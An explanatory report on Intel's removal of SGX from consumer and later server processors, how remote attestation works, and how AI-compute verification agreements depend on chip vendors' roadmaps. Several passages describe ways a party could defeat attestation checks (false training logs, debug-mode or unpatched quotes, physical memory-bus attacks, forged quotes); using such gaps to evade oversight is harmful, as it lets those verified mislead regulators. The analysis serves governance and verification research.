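# Intel's withdrawal of SGX and the dependence of AI verification on chip vendors' product plans

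## How do secure enclaves let one party check another's computer?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data shielded from the rest of the machine, including the owner's software. Phones use TEEs for fingerprint and face recognition and to guard cryptographic keys, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing," as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. Intel brought the technology to mass-market processors in 2015, according to *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022). Its version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), isolates part of one application. Strictly, an enclave is the program and memory that SGX isolates, but many writers call any TEE an enclave. Intel's newer TEE, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates a whole virtual machine, a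 simulated computer with its own operating system.

Besides keeping secrets, a TEE can give a remote party evidence of which program it is running. This is called remote attestation, and it interests researchers who want to verify agreements about AI. But their proposals then depend on features that chip companies design for other customers and can withdraw. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021 and 2022, and in October 2026 it announced that its server chips will also lose SGX after the generation code-named Diamond Rapids, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

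### The problem of the unseen machine

Suppose an AI developer tells a regulator that it ran a certain program on certain data and got a certain result, but the regulator cannot see the machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that whoever controls a computer can harm someone who relies on it. The controller can read the data, which breaks privacy, or can run a different program from the one requested and send back false results, which breaks what the paper calls veracity. The paper considers cloud companies and their customers, but under an AI agreement the party to worry about is the developer, which may own the machine and badly want a particular result.

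Model weights and training code are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer needs a way to satisfy the regulator without handing everything over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how confidential computing could provide one. The two sides, called the Prover and the Verifier, agree on a program in advance. The hardware runs it faithfully and without leaks, and a digital signature confirms that the result came from that program.

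Take an agreement that caps the compute of any one training run, meaning its total number of arithmetic operations, at 10²⁵. That is the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The developer keeps a training log, which records for each stretch of the run how many chips worked, how fast and for how long. A small program reads the log and adds up

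C = Σ (chips × operations per second per chip × seconds)

and then reports "under" if C is below the cap and "over" if it is not. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach the cap in just under 29 days. The verifier learns one word and nothing about the model, and as Baker and colleagues point out for pass-or-fail tests generally, so narrow an output leaves little room for anyone to extract secrets through it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists this very claim, that total training compute stayed under a threshold, among the properties that a TEE might let a developer demonstrate. He rates the approach as still in need of research and development where it has to work on AI chips and to the standard that governance requires.

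### One attestation from start to finish

Before the program runs, both sides read its source code and check that it adds correctly and leaks nothing. They also need what Trask and colleagues call a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets the same file, bit for bit. Without one, a verifier could tell that the machine was running some fixed program, but not which one.

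The developer's server then loads the program into an enclave, and the processor computes a hash of the contents. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. Changing a single digit of the input changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input that produces the same string. The hash that identifies the code loaded into a TEE is called its measurement. Gramine's *Introduction to SGX* defines SGX's measurement, MRENCLAVE, as a SHA-256 hash of the enclave's initial state. If the developer had secretly raised the cap in the program to 10²⁶, the measurement would be different.

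Software that loads in layers needs a little more. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, give the rule by which TDX updates its run-time measurements:

new value = SHA384(old value ‖ next item)

The sign ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every item and on their order, so nobody can add a component and then restore the old value.

Next the verifier sends a nonce, a single-use random number that prevents the developer from replaying an old answer. The program reads the log, produces a verdict and requests a report from the processor. The report contains the measurement, the identity of whoever signed the program, the processor's security version and a small field that the program can fill with any data. In the training-log case, this field should hold a hash of the nonce, the verdict and a fingerprint of the log, which ties all three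 to this run. The processor protects the report with an authentication code computed from a secret key inside the chip. Only the same chip can check this code, so no one outside can verify the report yet.

The same machine runs a second enclave, the quoting enclave, which Intel develops and signs. It checks the authentication code and then, as *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* explains, replaces the code with a signature from a private key. The result is a quote, a signed statement that people elsewhere can check with public certificates.

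The verifier then follows the chain of signatures up from the quote. The quoting enclave signed the quote with its attestation key. A key belonging to that particular machine certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the machine's key. The chain ends at Intel's root certificate, which the verifier must already have and trust. According to Cheng and colleagues, the verifier also checks that the nonce is correct, that Intel has revoked none of the keys, that the machine's protected components are up to date, and that the measurement matches the expected value. For the training-log program, the verifier gets that value by compiling the agreed source code itself. If every check passes, a genuine Intel processor loaded the agreed program, and that program output the word "under".

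### How much a quote proves

An enclave can produce a valid quote even when the verifier should not trust it. Intel shows this in a demonstration for developers, where a quote passes verification although the enclave is in debug mode. That mode opens the enclave's memory to inspection, and no production service should accept it. A second quote, from a machine that is behind on its security patches, passes with a warning, and Intel leaves the decision to accept the risk to the verifier's own policy. An agreement that relied on quotes would therefore need written rules about which measurements are acceptable and how old the patches may be.

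The training-log case has a larger gap. The measurement covers the program but not the log it reads, so a developer who supplies a false log gets a genuine quote for a wrong answer. Closing the gap requires producing or checking the log inside protected hardware too. This is harder because training happens on thousands of AI chips, not in a small enclave on a CPU. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns training methods that protect personal data, treats full training inside a CPU enclave as often impractical. It uses the enclave as a small trusted core that recomputes randomly chosen pieces of the work done on outside graphics chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests hashing the model's weights and code in a TEE, so that a verifier can check whether the model from training is the same one used in evaluation and deployment. Baker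 and colleagues would have the AI chips sign certificates of what they computed, with safeguards to prevent the developer from leaving some out.

The basic procedure works between organisations with real secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The model answered the questions inside a TEE on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, and only aggregate scores came out. The chip was in Google's own cloud, so Google owned both the model and the machine, which is close to the situation of a developer under an AI agreement. The evaluators had to assume that Google and the hardware manufacturer would not conspire against them.

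The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the training-log claim, it includes the program and its libraries, the processor, its internal microcode and the quoting enclave. Anyone can inspect and rebuild the program, but the microcode is closed. Trask and colleagues accept that users must trust the vendor for it. They argue that users already do so by relying on the vendor's signature, and that every customer gets the same microcode, so an operator cannot use it to single out a victim. Cheng and colleagues find a similar dependence on the vendor in TDX. Intel publishes the source code of several components, but users still have to trust that the version Intel signed is the version it published. A cloud customer may accept this, but a government that has to rely on chips from a rival's industry probably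 will not. Baker and colleagues count untrusted supply chains among the severe unsolved problems of using AI chips for verification.

### What the verifier needs from the vendor

Attestation requires TEE circuits and keys that must be built into the chip during manufacture. No later update can add the circuits. *SinClave* (2023) describes two keys burned into each SGX processor. Intel generates one and keeps a record of it, which later allows the company to recognise the chip as its own. The processor generates the other, and Intel does not know it.

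Intel must also keep supplying the collateral that a verifier needs to judge a quote, which consists of Intel's certificates, its lists of revoked keys and its data on current patch levels. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators of TDX servers, this collateral expires after 30 days, and someone must then fetch it again from Intel's certification service. Operators can store copies, and must do so in production, but the copies expire too. Operators must also register each server with Intel before its quotes will verify, and register it again after adding or swapping a processor and after some security updates. Even an owner who has paid for a server in full therefore needs Intel's cooperation from time to time to prove anything about it to an outsider.

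These systems also need continuing security updates. In an August advisory, Intel (2026) disclosed high-severity flaws in the TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines, and released firmware to fix them. Only Intel can issue such a fix, because the processor accepts the module only if it carries Intel's signature. Only Intel can fix the quoting enclave, for the same reason. According to Intel's guide, TDX's quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, so a server currently needs SGX switched on even to attest a TDX virtual machine.

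### Four ways to lose a feature

Vendor roadmap dependence is the reliance of a scheme on features whose future a supplier decides for its own commercial reasons. A verification scheme, meaning a set of technical and institutional checks by which one party confirms another's claims about its AI training or use, has this dependence if it needs quotes from one company's chips. The training-log program could lose its footing in any of these ways:

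- Removal: the vendor leaves the feature out of later chips. Existing machines can go on producing quotes, but a developer that buys new ones cannot run the check on them. SGX is the example, and Tom's Hardware reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.
- End of a supporting service: the chip keeps its circuits and keys, but the vendor stops running something that attestation needs. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists the company's older attestation service, EPID, as discontinued. Milder cases only force users to rewrite software. Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's customer forum, announced that two old versions of the interface to the certification service would close on 30 April 2026, six months later than first planned.
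- Redesign: a successor does a similar job in a different way. An agreement might name the measurement of one small program, while the new feature measures a whole virtual machine, operating system included. The parties then have more code to inspect and a new expected value to agree on.
- Restriction by price or product tier: the vendor still makes the feature but offers it only on some models, or only for an extra fee. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, a product with which Intel controls access to chip features commercially. A rule that every developer could afford to follow may become one that only large developers can.

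The risk that a vendor withdraws a TEE is separate from the better-known risk that TEEs are insecure. Ansari calls SGX's history cautionary and names the attacks Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, while Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. If an attacker breaks a TEE, a cheating developer may be able to forge a quote and deceive the verifier, whereas withdrawal leaves even an honest developer unable to produce a quote, so the verifier learns nothing. Better engineering makes TEEs harder to break but does little to prevent withdrawal, because a vendor can still drop a perfectly secure feature that sells poorly.

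Researchers keep finding flaws in older trusted execution environments (TEEs) after vendors have stopped fixing them. A verifier must then either accept attestation quotes from hardware with known flaws or reject quotes from developers who have done nothing wrong.

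## What did Intel remove, when and why?

Intel withdrew SGX twice, for different stated reasons and with much more notice the second time. While Intel was dropping SGX from client processors (the Core chips in personal computers), it was adding SGX to more of its server chips.

### From personal computers to data centres

SGX first shipped in 2015 in Skylake, the sixth generation of Core processors, according to HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022), a commentary from a firmware security firm. Core was an odd place to begin, because HardenedVault says SGX was mainly meant to solve the problem of trust between cloud companies and their customers. Clouds run on Xeon servers, but most of those did not get SGX for another six years. In the meantime Intel offered the SGX Card, an add-in board for servers whose own processors lacked the feature. CDRinfo's *RSA 2019* (2019) reported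 that Intel announced the card in February of that year, among several products meant to speed up the adoption of hardware security in data centres and clouds.

Mainstream Xeon chips first got SGX in 2021, with the Ice Lake generation. Intel also made the enclaves much bigger. Early enclaves had so little protected memory that a program with a lot of data had to keep moving pieces of it in and out, which slowed the program down. CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features* quoted a prediction that Ice Lake would remove much of this slowdown. Intel lists up to a terabyte of protected memory for machines with several processors from the later Xeon Max family.

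Intel was also removing SGX from its chips for personal computers at about the same time. On Intel's forum, the user Virgil2019, a customer, wrote that the 11th-generation chips no longer supported SGX and asked whether Intel would drop it altogether. Phoronix's *Intel SGX Enclaves Were Prone To Crashes On Linux* also dates the removal to the 11th generation, whose desktop models went on sale in 2021.

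The removal became widely known one generation later. Intel's datasheet for the 12th generation listed SGX as deprecated, and the press noticed in January 2022, largely because the new PCs could not play some Blu-ray discs. "Deprecated" usually means that a feature still works but users should prepare to do without it, whereas SGX was already gone from these chips. According to HardenedVault, the removal covered workstation and embedded chips as well as desktops and laptops. HardenedVault described SGX as a technology for "server-only markets" and still thought it very effective there. Many later accounts use the same description, which is now out of date because it suggests that SGX will stay on servers.

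### What Intel told its server customers

In early 2022, Anil Rao, an Intel vice president responsible for security architecture, sought to reassure Xeon buyers about SGX in *Rising to the Challenge*, a post on Intel's community site. He called SGX a cornerstone of the company's plans for confidential computing on Xeon. Intel had taken a different approach with client chips, he wrote, but Xeon was "full steam ahead" with SGX, and Intel would continue to support it in future Xeon platforms, both single-processor and multiprocessor. He presented TDX, which had not yet been released, as an addition that would let customers choose the kind of isolation they needed.

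Intel also has a support page on whether it will deprecate SGX on Xeon Scalable processors. Intel wrote there that it had "currently no plans" to do so on the supported processors, and referred readers to Rao's post for more. It last reviewed the page on 25 January 2022, the same month as the news about the 12th-generation chips.

The support page committed Intel to very little. "Currently" limits the answer to Intel's plans at the time, and "supported" limits it to processors that already had SGX, from which nobody expected Intel to remove it. Unlike the support page, Rao spoke of future platforms, but he gave no number of generations and no date. The most candid reply came from an Intel support employee, who told Virgil2019 that the company could not comment on future roadmaps and that server processors continued to support SGX.

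Intel's later products were consistent with all of these statements. The fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable had SGX, and so did Xeon 6. Customers also had some reason to think that TDX did not threaten SGX. When Intel launched the fourth generation, which included TDX, SecurityWeek wrote that TDX builds on SGX but does not replace it, and Dark Reading reported that the same chips would have larger enclaves. Later, in a post about extending TDX's protection to graphics chips, Intel still listed SGX systems among the products that customers could get immediately.

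Intel continued to promote SGX until shortly before the announcement. Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) advertised "Market leading Intel SGX and Intel TDX" on Xeon 6+, a chip that went on sale on 1 June 2026. Intel (2026) also listed the two technologies side by side in its platform security report for that year.

The advertising was accurate, because Xeon 6+ does have SGX. But chip companies settle a server processor's features years before they sell it, so Intel may well have been discussing the end of SGX when it made that slide. The date of the decision is not public. Someone who drafted an AI agreement in early 2022 and relied on Rao's post would have been right to expect SGX on new servers for several years, but could not have learned how many until Intel chose to announce it.

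### The announcement of October 2026

Intel announced the end of SGX on Friday 9 October 2026, in a newsroom opinion piece about confidential computing. Diamond Rapids, also known as Xeon 7, will be the last generation to include it. Benchmark.pl's *Intel mówi "dość”. Ta technologia przechodzi na emeryturę* (2026) reported the news that evening, and Tom's Hardware remarked the following Monday that SGX had reached Intel's mainstream servers just five years earlier.

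Diamond Rapids is not on sale yet. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, wrote on 19 November that the launch was due in 2027. Two exhibitors showed the chip at SC26, a supercomputing conference, one of them in a running server, but Intel did not show it. New SGX servers will therefore keep coming onto the market for some time after SGX's end was announced.

According to Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, Intel's support for existing machines until the early 2030s includes security updates. Antipov also reports that Intel has written a guide for developers who need to move from SGX to TDX or to confidential containers, which are packaged applications that run under TEE protection. No tool will convert every enclave automatically, so developers have work to do, but business customers have several years to complete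 the move.

"Early 2030s" is imprecise, and how long a server gets security updates depends on when the customer buys it. If the same limit applies to Diamond Rapids, a server bought at launch in 2027 would get updates for three to six years, and one bought in 2029 might get them for a year or two.

TDX currently relies on SGX to sign its quotes, so Intel will need another way to sign them on later chips. Antipov reports that Intel is improving TDX's attestation and preparing it for post-quantum cryptography, which is intended to withstand quantum computers.

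The withdrawal from server chips was far more orderly than the one from client chips. Virgil2019 learned of the client withdrawal by noticing that SGX was missing, but server customers already know the last generation with SGX, the successor and roughly when support will end, even though that last generation has not yet gone on sale. Intel closed its older attestation service, which affected chips that still had SGX, on a separate timetable.

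### Why client chips lost SGX

Intel's stated reason was that SGX did not suit personal computers. According to Rao, the company had moved its client plans towards "purpose-built security technologies" that matched the needs of PC users and its main PC industry partners. HardenedVault summarizes the official explanation as market reasons. Both imply that too few people wanted SGX on a PC, but neither includes a count of the programs that used it or the customers who asked for it. Low demand is therefore a reasonable inference from Intel's words, but the company has not documented it.

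Demand might have been low because SGX gave most laptop buyers little reason to want it. SGX protects data from whoever controls the machine, which is useful to a cloud customer. The owner usually controls a laptop, so the protection mostly serves someone else, such as a film studio that wants to prevent copying.

Software support was also slow to arrive. HardenedVault notes that Intel did not open SGX attestation through third parties to smaller companies until December 2018, more than three years after Skylake, and suggests that this was late for the market. Linux support took even longer. Intel submitted its first SGX code to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in April 2016. The developers thought many basic questions were still open, including what would protect the kernel from a malicious program hiding in an enclave, which the kernel cannot look inside.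 The code entered the standard kernel in February 2021, when SGX was already disappearing from client chips.

HardenedVault argues that SGX was too complicated. Intel had to build memory-encryption hardware, add special instructions in microcode and change the firmware of the separate management controller in its chips. Much of this code was closed, so outsiders could not audit it at a reasonable cost. HardenedVault also blames excessive marketing, especially in China, for expectations that collapsed in 2018. That was the year of L1TF, a flaw that let attackers read data from enclaves, and of a crash in cryptocurrency prices. Phoronix calls SGX's history "rather bouncy" and mentions a series of attacks. Some exploited speculative execution, in which a processor does work in advance in case it is needed. Plundervolt instead lowered the processor's voltage until it made mistakes.

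These criticisms have a lot of evidence behind them, but they do not explain why Intel removed SGX from one product line and not the other. The server chips needed much the same machinery, and Intel put SGX into its Ice Lake server chips after L1TF and Plundervolt were public knowledge. Intel is unlikely to have extended SGX to its most profitable customers if it thought the technology was beyond repair. It probably judged that an expensive and much-attacked feature was worth maintaining for data centres, where people paid for it, but not for laptops. If so, low demand was the main reason for the removal, and complexity and attacks contributed by raising the cost of serving the few PC users who did want SGX.

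### Why servers are to lose it

According to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), Intel attributes the server decision to the way its customers use the cloud. Antipov writes more specifically that the spread of TDX among cloud providers was one of Intel's main arguments for stopping work on SGX. He lists Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Cloud as providers that sell TDX-based services, and adds that Red Hat, Canonical and VMware are building TDX support into their software.

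Four years earlier, Rao had used the same kind of evidence in favour of SGX. He called investment by other companies "a sure indicator of the health and potential of a technology", and named Azure, Alibaba, IBM and OVH among the clouds that offered SGX. Three of those four are also on Antipov's list for TDX. Cloud providers had adopted SGX, as Rao said, but this did not tie Intel's customers to it, and once they had an alternative it was no longer a reason for Intel to maintain both technologies.

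A closely related problem is the work of adapting software. Antipov calls this the main problem with SGX, though his article does not make clear whether that is Intel's judgement or his own. To use SGX directly, developers have to find the part of their program that handles secrets, separate it from the rest and make it work within the limits of an enclave. That is reasonable for a small component that protects cryptographic keys. For a company with thousands of virtual servers, it adds work in development, in maintenance and whenever a program moves to another platform. A virtual machine under TDX can run the existing operating system and programs with few changes. Tools such as Gramine, which run ordinary Linux programs inside SGX enclaves, reduce the difference but do not remove it.

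Intel's own statements support the commentators here. Intel said that in the early years SGX mainly protected extremely sensitive data such as encryption keys, and that integrating it took "a fair amount of skill". It promoted TDX as the solution, writing on a support page last reviewed in July 2024 that isolating a whole virtual machine makes it simpler to move existing applications into a protected environment. According to SecurityWeek, cloud customers could in many cases turn on TDX with a simple setting. These statements don't prove how Intel weighed its reasons in 2026, but Intel had been making the same argument for TDX for years before it needed to justify a withdrawal.

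Security flaws are a weaker explanation, although SGX had plenty of them. HardenedVault points out that most attacks on SGX begin with control of the operating system's kernel. SGX doesn't trust the kernel but leaves it in charge of moving the enclave's memory in and out. An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore interrupt an enclave repeatedly, watch which parts of memory it touches and work out secrets from the pattern. Free software has made such attacks easy to carry out.

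Other attacks need physical access. Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (October 2025) responds to research from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing through. Where the data could take only a few possible values, they could build a dictionary that matched each encrypted value to its original. Two similar earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had worked on third-generation Xeon machines with older DDR4 memory. The new one extended the threat to DDR5 machines, including Xeon 6. Intel repeated its position that SGX is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer, because the cloud company has little to gain from physically tampering with its own servers, but a developer under an AI agreement might gain a great deal from doing so.

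However, security flaws alone are unlikely to explain the decision, because TDX, which Intel kept, has had serious flaws too. In August 2025 Intel disclosed a high-severity flaw in the memory subsystem of some Xeon 6 processors that could give an attacker extra privileges when the machine was using either SGX or TDX (Intel, 2025). A year later, the TDX module itself needed urgent repairs. Years of attacks may still have counted against SGX when Intel chose which technology to keep, by making it more expensive to maintain and harder to sell, but this is an inference.

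Another inference, from LeMagIT, is that Intel was implicitly admitting, nine years late, that its rival AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. The dates fit, because in 2017, nine years before the announcement, AMD began selling server chips that encrypt whole virtual machines, a design much closer to TDX than to SGX. Intel's stated reason is about customers, but that is weak evidence against the theory, since Intel would have little wish to credit a competitor in public. Still, AMD's design was a threat only because hosting companies liked it. Competition from AMD and the preference for whole virtual machines are therefore hard to separate on this evidence, and both may describe the same lost sales.

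Some SGX users had needs similar to those of an AI verifier. Rao wrote that services which let several parties work on pooled data, while each kept its own data private, were among the top uses of confidential computing. By 2022, the University of California, San Francisco had used an SGX-based service to test algorithms for medical devices on data from several outside organisations, without exposing the patients' records or the developers' AI models. But such customers were a small part of the market. Most buyers wanted to move ordinary software into the cloud with as little effort as possible, and Intel planned its chips for them.

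## What stopped working when consumer chips lost SGX?

The clearest loss was PC playback of Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K films. Only one program was licensed to play these discs on a PC, and it needed SGX. Blockchain networks that used SGX lost less, because they could move to servers or change their own rules.

### Why a film disc needed an enclave

A PC that plays an encrypted film has to hold the decryption keys, so film studios wanted hardware that would keep those keys from the PC's owner. Copyright and Technology's *MovieLabs Releases Best Practices for Video Content Protection* (2013) summarised best practices from MovieLabs, the studios' joint research organisation. One was that devices should have a hardware root of trust, a component whose security does not depend on ordinary software, and run it in a secure execution environment so that keys would have fewer chances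 to leak.

The binding rules came from AACS LA, the company that licenses the encryption on Blu-ray discs. AACS LA told the US Copyright Office in a filing that the film industry had insisted on much better protection for Ultra HD films. It spent two years on a new system, AACS2, and launched it in September 2015 with its own licence agreements and security rules. Intel had founded AACS LA with Disney, Warner Bros., Microsoft, Sony and three other companies, and AACS LA's rules later excluded Intel's own new chips.

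The software company CyberLink relied on SGX to meet the rules. Its player, PowerDVD, was the only software licensed to play Ultra HD discs on PCs, according to *SoK*, a study by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues of attacks on SGX and how well products recover from them. The researchers reverse-engineered PowerDVD and found that it came without the keys for Ultra HD discs and had to download them at least once. One of its enclaves first attested to CyberLink's server. If the attestation succeeded, the server sent a package with all the keys the player needed. The enclave decrypted the package and then sealed it, which means encrypting it again so that only CyberLink's enclaves on the same processor could open it. The keys were then on the customer's PC, in a form the customer should not have been able to read.

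### What owners of newer PCs found

Intel confirmed on a support page that PCs with 11th-generation or newer Core chips cannot play Ultra HD discs. They can still play ordinary high-definition Blu-rays. Someone who replaced an old PC with a newer one could therefore be unable to watch films they had already bought. Choosing an AMD processor did not help, because SGX exists only on Intel chips.

CyberLink had to use SGX to protect the keys. In October 2021, PowerDVD Moderator, an official account on CyberLink's forum, explained that a licensed player must protect video during playback with a hardware-enforced method, and that SGX was the only one available.

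CyberLink's *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* recommends staying with Intel Core chips of the 7th to 10th generations, and checking before any update to Windows or Intel's drivers that the new version still supports SGX. CyberLink had earlier gone further, and in January 2022 The FPS Review quoted it as suggesting that users consider not moving to Windows 11 or updating Intel's drivers at all. Customers who followed that advice might have kept their film player working but missed security fixes. Dell's *PowerDVD unable to play UHD-BD video* told customers that Intel recommended against using SGX on the platforms code-named Comet Lake and Rocket Lake, but Comet Lake chips belong to the 10th generation, which CyberLink was telling people to keep.

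Old machines soon lost the feature too. CyberLink ended support for Ultra HD discs in PowerDVD 20, 21 and 22 as of November 2023. On the Tom's Hardware forum, whatever_gong82 reported in *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray* that an update of 25 January 2024 then removed playback from software people had already paid for. A user in another forum thread, *Jan 2024 PowerDVD 22 patch removes UHD support!* (2024), found that the last version with the feature had disappeared from CyberLink's website. CyberLink announced that playback was "no longer possible" on Windows PCs as of April 2025. Intel's closure of its older attestation service may explain that date, because PowerDVD needed attestation to fetch its keys, but this is an inference.

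There is no sign that anyone approved a replacement for SGX on PCs. In October 2023, an anonymous user asked on Microsoft's forum whether a solution was coming (*4K BluRay Playback on Windows*, 2023). The user had seen no statement from Microsoft about it, and complained that pirated copies played fine while legally bought discs did not.

The discs still played in standalone Ultra HD players, which don't rely on a PC's processor. Inverse's *Intel is cutting Blu-Ray support from next-gen processors* said few people would miss the feature, noting that no title had sold a million Blu-ray discs in 2021, compared with nearly 20 a decade earlier. The article was probably right about the size of the market, but it mistakenly reported that all copy-protected Blu-rays would stop playing on the new chips. It also suggested buying a used PlayStation 3 or 4, neither of which can play Ultra HD discs.

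SGX was not protecting the films very well by then. Van Schaik and colleagues found that CyberLink's server gave keys even to PCs that were missing fixes for known SGX flaws. Most PCs received these fixes through updates from the motherboard's manufacturer. Across the six manufacturers the researchers measured, the median time from a flaw's public disclosure to an update ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and owners often then had to install the update by hand. Refusing keys to unpatched PCs would therefore have turned away many paying customers. But supplying them let the researchers extract keys from an unpatched PC and play an unmodified disc on a computer without SGX. Honest owners of new PCs, meanwhile, could not play their films. The withdrawal also made CyberLink's dilemma worse, since every PC that could still play the discs was getting older, and some could no longer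 reach a fully trusted status.

### A network that had already chosen servers

Secret Network is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Most blockchains let anyone read the data in their smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger and can move money. Secret Network keeps this data private by running the contracts in SGX enclaves. A new computer must publish an attestation before it can join. The existing members check its measurement and whether its hardware is secure against known flaws. If it passes, they send it an encrypted copy of the secret from which the network derives its keys.

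The loss of client SGX had little effect on this design, because the network's documentation already called for server hardware. Its checks were looser, and van Schaik and colleagues found that some non-server machines could also join. They cited laptops with Ice Lake chips as an example of the added exposure to attack. Intel's change to client chips therefore mainly ruled out future machines that the network had not meant to admit.

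The current rules are stricter. Secret Network's *SGX prerequisites* lists acceptable families of Xeon chips and rules out newer client Core processors. The enclave also needs two gigabytes of protected memory, which excludes some older servers. One type of Microsoft Azure cloud machine, for example, has SGX but at most 168 megabytes of protected memory. An operator also needs at least 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The effect on participation is undocumented, but costs probably did not fall. In *New Enclave Attestation Method with ECDSA*, a discussion among the network's developers, one participant expected a newer attestation method to let operators choose from more server chips, but not to make the hardware cheaper.

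Secret Network has since made SGX unnecessary for some participants. Its *Non-SGX Node (Beta)* describes a computer that runs no enclave and instead fetches a record of what an enclave did elsewhere, including every change to stored data. The computer applies those changes to its own copy of the ledger and reaches the same state. This makes it easier to keep a full copy of the ledger, but somebody still has to run the enclaves that produce the records.

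Operators could still use servers with SGX. When a user on the forum of Phala, another network, asked what the plan was for its operators now that 11th-generation chips lacked SGX, the reply in *Intel SGX & 11th gen CPUs* was that Intel had dropped the feature only from consumer processors. Kima, a newer network, likewise asks its operators for Xeon servers with SGX in *Hardware and Operating System Requirements*, which has a list of chips from 2024. Intel's announcement of October 2026 limits that option. Secret Network warns operators not to rent TDX machines because they cannot load its enclave, so unless the network changes its design, it will depend on a shrinking stock of SGX servers after Diamond Rapids.

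### Waiting instead of mining

Intel itself had built a method on SGX for choosing which computer adds the next block of entries to a blockchain. Bitcoin makes computers race to solve a puzzle, which is known as mining. LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Sawtooth Blockchain Security (Part One)* (2018) put Bitcoin's electricity use at about 2.5 gigawatts, compared with 3.1 for Ireland. Intel's method, called proof of elapsed time, was a lottery that used less electricity. It was offered in Hyperledger Sawtooth, a blockchain platform for businesses that Intel contributed to the Hyperledger open-source project.

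Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Certificate Attacks Against Proof-of-Elapsed-Time And Their Countermeasures*, explain how it works. Each computer joins by attesting that it runs the agreed enclave. In every round the enclave draws a random waiting time, and the computer waits. When the time is up, the enclave checks the clock and signs a certificate, and the computer with the shortest wait adds the block. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution. If n computers each draw a time with mean m, the chance that all of them are still waiting after time t is

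(e^(−t/m))ⁿ = e^(−nt/m)

The shortest wait therefore averages m/n, and each computer has a 1/n chance of winning. With 100 computers and a mean wait of 50 minutes, a new block would appear about every 30 seconds, with hardly any computation. The lottery would fail without a trusted enclave, because anyone could claim to have drawn a very short time and waited it out.

The enclave also needed Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller in the machine, to get the time, because SGX has no trusted clock of its own. Developers with a sponsor at Intel started a redesign. LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *Proof of Elapsed Time 2* describes it as an experimental protocol that still uses SGX but not its secure timer or counters.

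Sawtooth's users could also switch a running network to a method that needed no special hardware, such as one in which the members vote on each block. Voting becomes slow in large groups, but it suits a limited set of known members, which many business networks have. Hyperledger archived Sawtooth in February 2024 at its maintainers' request, and its developers planned to continue maintenance releases elsewhere. Nothing connects the archiving to the end of client SGX. Wang and colleagues name two companies that used Sawtooth but don't show that either ran the lottery on client chips. The case is therefore better evidence of how deeply a design can depend on one vendor's parts than of damage from losing them.

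### How far an AI agreement resembles these cases

CyberLink posted its explanation on its forum after the first chips without SGX went on sale, too late to warn early buyers. Secret Network got little more notice, but it needed less because its operators could still buy server chips with SGX. The groups also differed in who could approve a substitute. Secret Network's developers could rewrite their own requirements, and Sawtooth's users could vote for another method. CyberLink depended on a licence that other companies controlled, and its customers could only keep using their old PCs until the player stopped supporting those too.

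An AI agreement would probably resemble the Blu-ray case most closely, with the developer in the position of the PC's owner and the verifier in that of CyberLink's server. If the agreement required an SGX quote for the training-log program, a developer whose new servers couldn't produce one would need the other parties to accept a replacement. AACS LA had little reason to hurry, since people could still buy standalone players. A government might have a reason to delay, if it didn't want its own developers inspected.

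The AI agreement differs from the consumer case in important ways, some of which favour the agreement. PC owners buy machines one at a time and rarely plan for losing a processor feature, whereas an AI developer could stockpile SGX servers. It would not need many to run a small program that adds up a training log. Data centres also have staff to install security updates, so a verifier that insisted on patched machines would exclude fewer honest participants than CyberLink would have.

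Other differences make the AI case harder. A film studio whose keys leak can revoke them and use new ones on future discs, but a verifier has no such remedy for a forged quote it never detects. When CyberLink's server rejected a PC, the studio's film stayed protected and the owner could buy a standalone player, but if a verifier rejects a developer's quote, the training run may continue unchecked.

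## How can attestation end while the chips still run?

On 2 April 2025 Intel closed the online service that checked quotes under EPID, the older of its two attestation methods. SGX chips that could use only EPID kept running enclaves, but outsiders could no longer verify what the chips were running. Some of these chips were still due more than two years of security updates.

### Two ways to check a quote

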